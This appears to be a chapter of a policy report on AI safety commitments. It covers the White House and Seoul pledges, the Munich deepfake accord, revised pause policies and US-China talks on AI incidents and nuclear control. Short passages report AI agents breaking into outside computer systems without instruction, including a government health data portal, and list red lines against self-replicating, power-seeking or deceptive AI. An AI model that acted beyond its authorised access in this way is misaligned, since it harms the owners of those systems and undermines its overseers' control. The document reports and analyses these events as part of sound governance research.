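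In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator required. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

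The average score was about 53% (the published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results). OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%. The difference exactly matches the three points that the longer version of the paper gives Palantir by default, on the grounds that Palantir does not develop frontier models.

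One of the indicators on weights shows how strict the scoring was. In the White House text, companies are asked to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to state publicly that it restricts access to the weights themselves. Cohere, a Canadian developer, wrote that only authorised employees who need it for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Wang and colleagues gave it no point, because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Anthropic also got no point, because its policy described tools for managing access but did not mention weights specifically. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned the point.

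Cohere may well keep its weights on that infrastructure, and so have kept its promise despite scoring zero, because a zero means only that the reviewers found too little public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information about their models, but not proof that they had kept the other seven commitments, and they have good reason not to publish details of their security that could help thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

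High scores can also be misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%, but half of them make no such models and received the points automatically. All 16 reported what their models can do, but almost any company would do this to sell its product. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership counts as attendance on the five-step scale. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

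The differences in score between groups may also partly reflect which companies joined each one. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest, but its members also have the most reason to test powerful models. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much they changed.

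A company can also earn a point for a weak effort. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. He thought the commitment was worded so loosely that even a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably complied. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The article also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week, but a company that tests this briefly can still report that it did red-teaming.

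The commitments' narrow scope was another weakness. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4, so it didn't apply to a new model that was slightly weaker. In September the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. They were meant to last until laws on the same subjects came into force, and they lasted longer than Biden's executive order on AI.

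### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

In February 2024, technology companies went to the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political leaders, military officials and others who work on security, and announced an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. More than four billion people were eligible to vote in those elections. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) described the accord as a pact to adopt "reasonable precautions". Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok sent executives to the announcement, and the number of signatories reached 27.

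*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) lists eight steps for the companies to take through 2024. The companies would develop ways to identify AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, and look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They would also share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and help voters recognise fakes.

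Much of the accord's wording does not commit anyone to a result. The companies were "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" machine-readable labels "as appropriate". The definition of deceptive content covers audio, video and images but not text, so a chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date in writing fell outside the accord. The accord also exempts models intended for research or mainly for business customers.

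A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which compared the promises with the companies' own accounts. Companies had three chances to report: in reply to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, in updates on the accord's website that September, and in reply to the Brennan Center's own request in December. The Center rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or either not met or not reported. It left out commitments that didn't apply to a company's business. ARM, for example, designs processors and has no platform on which to label videos.

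About 85% of the companies gave Senator Warner some information. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, the companies that reported covered an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on many of them. The social network X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not name any specific action they had taken.

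These ratings measure reporting much more than conduct. The reviewers accepted every claim as truthful without verifying it, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Google earned only a partial rating for public education in its website update, where it wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy. It earned the full rating in its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for media literacy programmes and information panels about elections. Google had not necessarily done more by the time it wrote the letter. About two thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had sent no report, some of which may have done useful work.

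The response rates suggest that it matters who asks. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and could make trouble for a company that ignored him, which neither the accord's website nor a research institute could do. Some companies may also have seen little point in answering a similar question twice. According to the Munich Security Conference, it continued the dialogue with a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable of 25 representatives in February 2025, but these meetings did not give the public a common standard for judging the companies' work. The Brennan Center also objected that the accord had not included civil society groups, which could have helped to check it.

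The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This is only weak evidence that the accord worked, because nobody knows how many convincing fakes there would have been without it, or whether they would have changed any votes.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments go further, because companies agreed to decide in advance when they would stop. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government.

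Suppose a company decides that its models must not give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, then finds in testing that a new model does. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, add filters and test it again. If the model still gives such help, the company has to withhold it or stop developing it. However, each company sets its own threshold, chooses its own tests and interprets the results itself.

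Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more by February 2025. A month after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from 11 of the 20, though xAI's was only a draft. By December 2025 it had added Nvidia's, for a total of 12. METR then counted six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three from China.

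Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit opened. If the other nine companies published theirs because of the Seoul summit, the formula of Hovi and colleagues gives a score of (12 − 3) / (20 − 3), or about 0.53. If five of the nine would have published anyway, the score falls to (12 − 8) / (20 − 8), or one third. Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in February 2025, when the deadline fell. They are unlikely to have all finished then by coincidence, so the summit at least influenced the timing. This is better evidence of an adopted policy than exists for REAIM or the UN Dialogue.

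xAI published a draft but missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It included Meta, which had published a framework, because it assessed the contents as well as the publication date.

A framework is useful only if the company also reports how new models perform under it, and these reports have sometimes come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for such reports, so it is hard to say that either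 company broke a promise, but a report published after a release cannot help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is safe.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they acknowledge may be natural in a young field. They also found the wording too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. Parts of these documents do not meet the definition of a commitment used for the other forums.

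The Future of Life Institute's ratings cover more than the frameworks. For its *2026 Summer AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The comparison between companies is informative even if the institute, which campaigns on the issue, grades harshly. DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul, failed, but so did two signatories, xAI and Mistral. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put Mistral last. Signing did not guarantee a better grade, though only two of the nine companies had not signed, which is too few for a proper test.

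### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the first AI summit. The policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep pace with their dangers. It was the best-known promise of this kind, and the Seoul clause on not developing or deploying a model closely resembles it. According to METR's *Published company policies*, the third major version appeared in February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. By November Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

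The reason was competition. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, the dangerous systems still get built, perhaps by a company that takes fewer precautions, and the developer that stopped loses money and influence.

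But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is hard, and pausing is hardest when a rival is close behind. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no general duty to pause in that situation, and it decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Every other developer can give the same reason for continuing, and if they all do, none will pause.

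The Seoul text made this retreat easier. Under the version reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company makes its reasons public. This is sensible in a new science, because a threshold set in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the clause also lets a company drop a commitment because it is too demanding. Anthropic could therefore abandon the most demanding part of its policy and still claim to be keeping its word.

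OpenAI had already made a similar change to Anthropic's in April 2025, when it wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By July 2026, the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause. Axios reported that the experts called this "moving the goalposts". Neither Britain nor South Korea, the two governments that had secured the Seoul commitments, is known to have objected publicly.

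A company can still act carefully without a firm promise. Anthropic earned the highest grade in the index five months after the change, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after security incidents that summer. But competitors and governments can no longer count on such a pause, which is a loss for supporters of dialogue.

Conditional promises might still be useful if they matched. Several developers could each promise to pause at a defined level of danger if the others did too, with an outside body to confirm that everyone had stopped. That would answer Anthropic's argument about competition, and a forum should be able to arrange such an agreement. The Seoul commitments do not link one company's restraint to another's.

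### Which promises companies kept

The table compares six promises from the three texts. The judgements of cost and precision are rough.

| Promise | Cost to the company | Precision | Ease of checking | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do (White House) | Very low; it helps sales | Fairly high | Easy | All 16 companies |
| Test for every listed type of risk (White House) | Moderate | Fairly high | Hard unless the company publishes details | Public evidence from two of 16 |
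| Restrict access to model weights (White House) | Moderate | Fairly high | Hard from outside | Public evidence from three of 16, not counting default points |
| Tell the public about work against election fakes (Munich) | Low | Low | Easy | Fewer than half of 27 posted an update |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low to moderate | High on the date, low on the contents | Easy | 11 of 20 a month after the deadline, including a draft; 12 by December 2025 |
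| Hold back a model if its risks stay too high (Seoul) | Potentially very high | Low; each company sets its own threshold | Hard | Reviewers say four leading developers weakened their pause promises |

The burden of a promise partly explains whether companies kept it. Every company reported its models' abilities, but leading developers weakened the promise that could lose them their place in the market. Ease was not enough at Munich, though, where updating a website would have taken an employee a few days. The accord gave examples of what a company might tell the public but set no format or deadline. Most of the companies answered when Warner asked them directly.

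The missing frameworks are harder to explain. Chayes and Chayes would look first for a lack of capacity, and a small developer may have few people who can design tests for biological risks. IBM and Samsung are large companies, so that explanation does not fit them, but they have less reason to write about catastrophic risks because neither is a leading developer of frontier models. Neither explanation fits Mistral, which presents itself as Europe's alternative to the American developers. The weakened promises to pause fit better with the warning by Downs and his colleagues that deep agreements need stronger enforcement.

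The costly promises are also the hardest to check, so the record doesn't always show whether a company was unwilling to keep them or kept them without saying so. For example, a company that protects its model weights very well may look the same from outside as one that hardly protects them. A government institute could inspect the protection in private and publish only whether the company met an agreed standard. This would show the public whether the company had kept its promise while revealing very little to thieves.

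### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

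If the earlier pledges are a guide, the companies will set up the committees and appoint the auditors. These steps are cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can see whether a company has taken them. An outside auditor is also an improvement on the 2023 commitments and the Munich accord, neither of which had a system for checking compliance. For Anthropic, part of the promise adds little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) records that Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

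An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. Auditors could use the safety frameworks that all six signatories have published. But an auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own framework would not have objected after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, because the company would have been following the new version. The auditor would also have to work with the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. A stricter auditor would judge whether the framework is good enough, or hold every company to the same standard, such as one set by law.

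An auditor has more reason to be lenient when the company it audits hires and pays it directly and can replace it. After the Munich accord, the Brennan Center suggested that signatories pay into a common fund, with a board of independent experts to supervise the auditors.

The new accord only partly addresses competition. The six signatories should worry less about each other because they accepted the same controls, but no Chinese or European developer signed, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft. A signatory that wants to release a risky model can still justify it by citing a competitor outside the accord.

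Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done, and what they changed because of a commitment, within about six months of making it, which for this accord would mean by the end of March 2027. Reports that name the auditors, describe what they could inspect and list the faults they found would be better than anything that followed the 2023 commitments. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor objects to a model that a company is about to release and its competitors are not waiting.

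## Unofficial and official talks between rival powers

The White House accord does not cover Chinese developers, and only an arrangement between the United States and China could cover them. Experts from both countries have met privately for years. Supporters of these meetings think a few well-connected people can achieve more in private than thousands can at a conference, and the Cold War offers some support for this view. On AI, the experts have agreed on much more detailed texts than their governments have, but there is little sign that either government changed its policy as a result.

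### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. The meetings became a regular series and are still the usual model for Track 2 talks.

A participant in unofficial talks can raise an idea that a diplomat could not mention without appearing to offer a concession. Experts from the other side explain what their generals would object to, and the group revises the idea or drops it. Participants who still like the idea describe it to officials at home, who can adopt it, ignore it or deny having heard of it, so governments risk very little. Finding the right participants is difficult because they need enough independence to depart from official positions and enough access to get a hearing at home, and the people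 with the best access are often the least free to speak.

Supporters most often cite missile defence as a success. In the early 1960s, most people saw a shield against nuclear missiles as purely protective, but some American scientists and strategists thought it was dangerous. They argued that if one country built interceptors, the other would build more missiles to get past them, and that in a crisis the country with the shield might strike first, hoping to stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the engineer Jack Ruina presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. The Soviet participants did not accept it, and neither did Premier Alexei Kosygin when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to him in June 1967. But in May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two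 defended areas with 100 interceptors each.

Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), attributes the idea behind the treaty to a community of American experts. In Adler's account, they first persuaded their own government, which based its negotiating position on the idea. The idea then spread to Soviet experts and officials through Pugwash's private international talks and other contacts.

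Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, gives the international contacts more credit. Soviet scientists heard the argument from American colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and some later repeated it to their own leaders. According to Evangelista, a few scientists could matter so much because, although hardly anyone outside the Soviet leadership could influence its policy, nobody could stop the leaders from acting once they changed their minds.

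The rival explanation is that both countries limited missile defences because they were expensive and did not work well. McNamara argued publicly in 1967 that even a $40 billion shield would not protect the country, since the Soviet Union could add missiles. Two years later the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American programme. The Soviet Union faced a race against a richer country with better electronics. Later events also fit this explanation. The United States shut down its only completed site in 1976, within months of bringing it into full operation, although the treaty allowed it. In 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers, it left the treaty. If neither country much wanted a shield in 1972, the treaty was shallow in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

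Cost does not fully explain the change in Soviet thinking, because missile defence was already expensive when Kosygin rejected limits on it. However, the American programme moved from proposal to construction between 1967 and 1972, and that alone could have made limits more attractive to Moscow. The timing therefore fits both this explanation and persuasion by the scientists. Most likely, cost and fear of an American lead made Soviet leaders willing to listen, while the scientists gave them a reason to see limits on defence as safer for both sides. Even if the scientists played only this limited role, the evidence that Pugwash influenced policy is much better than the evidence for any AI forum. Historians know who made the argument, where they made it and who carried it to the Soviet leadership, and the process ended in a binding treaty.

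### Scientists' talks on AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, England, in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, signed later statements. The discussions are private, but the participants publish what they agree on, so they address the public as well as officials.

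The table sets the main proposals from the first four meetings beside the official step that most resembles each of them.

| Meeting | Main proposals | Nearest official step |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Governments should register models above a set level of capability; at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety | American reporting rules for very large training runs, issued the same month and revoked in January 2025 |
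| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers | Promise by ministers at the Seoul summit to work on risk thresholds, which China did not sign |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; safety assurances from developers; research on verification | American and Chinese plan for an incident channel, September 2026 |
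| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment; red lines that outsiders can verify | Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2025 |

The resemblances are weak evidence of influence. President Biden signed the order containing the American reporting rules a day before the scientists released their Ditchley statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The incident channel looks like a more likely case of influence because it came two years after the Venice meeting, but Chinese leaders were already interested in an emergency line in November 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

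The Beijing red lines provide a better test of whether scientists' agreements influence their governments. Prominent Chinese scientists signed them in March 2024, and two months later American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of uncontrolled AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to American export controls. The delegates may have had private worries that they did not want to reveal to a rival, but their behaviour gives no sign that the red lines had influenced official policy.

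Chinese policy paid more attention to the subject afterwards. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, though the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", and Chinese officials use it for the control of political content as well as for dangerous models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, report that recent Chinese policy documents include guidelines for trustworthy AI that address the loss of control. The scientists may well have contributed. Yao is eminent enough that Xi Jinping wrote to him personally in June 2024. But Yao and his colleagues advise their government whether or not they meet foreigners, so their influence may be of the domestic kind that Adler described.

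Some channels are older and less public. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. These meetings probably helped the participants understand each other, but that is not yet the same as understanding between governments.

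Ideas can also travel from governments to experts. The report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led came out of a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors included people from the universities of Cambridge and Southampton, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and a Moscow diplomatic institute, but everyone in the writing group belonged to a Chinese institution or the conference. The report recommends a framework centred on the UN, which is the Chinese government's position, and criticises technology controls as zero-sum thinking. These views may be sincere, and many people outside China share them. But an American official would have learned little from the recommendation beyond what the Chinese government had already said in public.

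### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The official talks between the United States and China fell short of their early ambitions. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and a large American delegation went to Geneva the following May. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to regard any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. This suspicion was not unreasonable, since the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the same time.

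Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but said it showed little interest.

Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A new danger thus seems to have revived the talks, after years of expert warnings had failed to keep them going. Experts could still have been useful then, because officials who suddenly want an agreement need proposals. American arms controllers played roughly that role in Adler's account, but there is no public evidence that officials have taken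 up a particular AI proposal from experts in the same way.

In September 2026, before Trump and Xi met in Washington, U.S. and Chinese officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to use the new term.

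Trade officials run the US-China dialogue on AI. The first session took place within the two countries' regular economic consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's leaders. Both have direct access to their presidents, which a group of technical experts would lack. But with trade officials in charge, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about accidents. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

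In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone instructing them to. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack. A call through the channel within the hour, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

However, someone in Washington first has to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down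 a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. That distinction matters for the channel's design because a government will report an accident much more readily than an operation it ordered.

It is also unclear who would answer. An investor quoted in The Straits Times wondered who would sit at each end and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Older hotlines show that a channel works only if both governments want to use it during a quarrel, when each has reason to show displeasure by staying silent. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

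Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two countries to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced a different result, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

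This sounds much broader than the nuclear statement, but there is less to support it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That wording does not limit any military system. The main gap in Bessent's version, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, is that he did not specify whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval is enough, a general could start a campaign and leave software to choose thousands of targets within a day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of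 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding.

The September announcement counts as an agreed text on the five-step scale, but the Shenzhen understanding does not yet reach that step. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place or the incident channel is working.

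### Testing the nuclear statement

The Biden–Xi statement is the strongest candidate for a success, because two rivals publicly agreed to it and it concerns the worst possible outcome, nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the two presidents referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could let software analyse radar data, recommend targets and transmit orders without contradicting the statement, as long as a person made the final decision.

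| Text | What people must control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Its own policy | Not involved |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI | Voted against | Abstained |
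| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations | Announced it | Confirmed only the general principle of human control |

The statement reflected existing US policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for more than just the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made the same commitment that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do so too.

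China's agreement in Peru was a real diplomatic change. It had not made such a declaration before, and two months earlier it had declined to endorse the REAIM text from Seoul, which contained a broader clause on nuclear weapons. The agreement probably did not change how China controls its weapons, because its leaders have always kept tight control of nuclear decisions and are unlikely to have planned to give them to a machine. The statement therefore seems to have required little practical change from either country.

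Nobody can verify it either. The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with the missile defence treaty by satellite, because a shield needed huge radars that took years to build. Satellites can't show what software does in a command bunker, and a programmer could change it overnight. Even an inspector in the bunker might see a person at the console and not know how much that person relied on the software. If software reports an incoming attack and the president has ten minutes to respond, the president's decision may rest on little more than trust in the software.

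Verification matters less here because, as in Game A, neither side has much to gain from cheating. But a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a response even if Moscow was destroyed. It still relied on a crew in a protected bunker to make the final decision, which suggests that even Soviet planners under severe pressure did not want to leave it to a machine. The statement may make it slightly easier for officials in either country to resist pressure to automate retaliation in future, which would be worthwhile even if nobody could observe it.

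A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

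The American vote is compatible with the Peru statement, though it looks like a reversal. The resolution covers whole systems, while the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a network automatically reroutes a president's order around a damaged cable, a person has still decided to use the weapon, as the statement requires, but a critic could argue that nobody controlled that part of the communications system. The resolution also makes a demand of the nuclear powers and links it to disarmament, whereas Biden and Xi chose the wording of their statement.

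Other votes on the same day help narrow down the motives. The United States and Russia also opposed resolution 80/58, which only arranged talks on military AI, so they may have been objecting to UN involvement in general. Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection must have been to the nuclear text in particular, even though both had promised human control three years earlier. A reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals, which RSIS saw behind the A Coruña text, would explain their votes better than a wish to automate a launch, but this is an analyst's explanation, not one the governments gave.

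The small forum therefore won the agreement of two nuclear powers, while the large one won over none. But the larger group asked for more. It also showed that the nuclear powers' support for human control weakens when other countries try to define that control, which no private meeting would have revealed.

### Who is left out

Talks with few participants are easier partly because they exclude most of the people their results affect. A nuclear war between the United States and China would harm farmers in Brazil and Nigeria, whose governments had no part in the Peru statement. Less dramatic AI incidents have already crossed borders. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the new channel, so that arrangement would not have required anyone to warn it.

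The excluded groups also lose the chance to question what counts as a danger. Officials from two leading AI powers will think first of attacks on each other's infrastructure. A human rights group might ask about the surveillance systems both countries export, which neither government has much reason to raise. The scientists' dialogues are more independent, but their organisers choose whom to invite.

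When a journalist asked whether China's dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's abstention when the UN voted on AI in nuclear command gives some reason to doubt its commitment to that position. But China did support a role for the UN in which the United States shows little interest, so the bilateral channel may be the only one in which both countries will discuss AI incidents seriously.

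As with UNIDIR's closed sessions, secrecy makes it hard to judge what private talks achieve. Historians could assess Pugwash only decades later, after participants had talked and archives had opened. If an expert from Tsinghua or Brookings changed an official's mind in 2024, the evidence may still be classified. Organisers could reduce the problem without naming speakers by publishing the proposals they sent to governments and when they sent them. Anyone could then look for the same ideas in later policies.

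Private negotiations can also produce an agreement that other countries can join. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident on its territory could affect them. Washington and Beijing could privately agree on a definition of a serious AI incident, then publish it and let other countries join the alert system. Australia would be an obvious early member.

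## What the cases share and where they differ

An agreement changes little until a ministry or company acts on it, and most forums on AI security have stopped before that point. The table compares them with the UN's much older talks on state behavior in cyberspace. The last column gives the furthest step on the five-step scale at which there is evidence that the forum made a difference, and how good that evidence is.

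| Forum | Participants | Who decides | Precision of commitments | Outside checking | Leading powers | Furthest step; evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | States; others observe | States, by consensus | Low | None | All present; Russia and the United States resist binding rules | Agreed text; strong |
| REAIM summits | States, companies, researchers, civil society | Each state for itself | Low, but rising | None | China and the United States did not endorse the latest text | Adopted policy; weak |
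| UN exchanges on military AI | States; others may speak | Nothing to decide | None made | None | United States stayed away | Attendance; strong |
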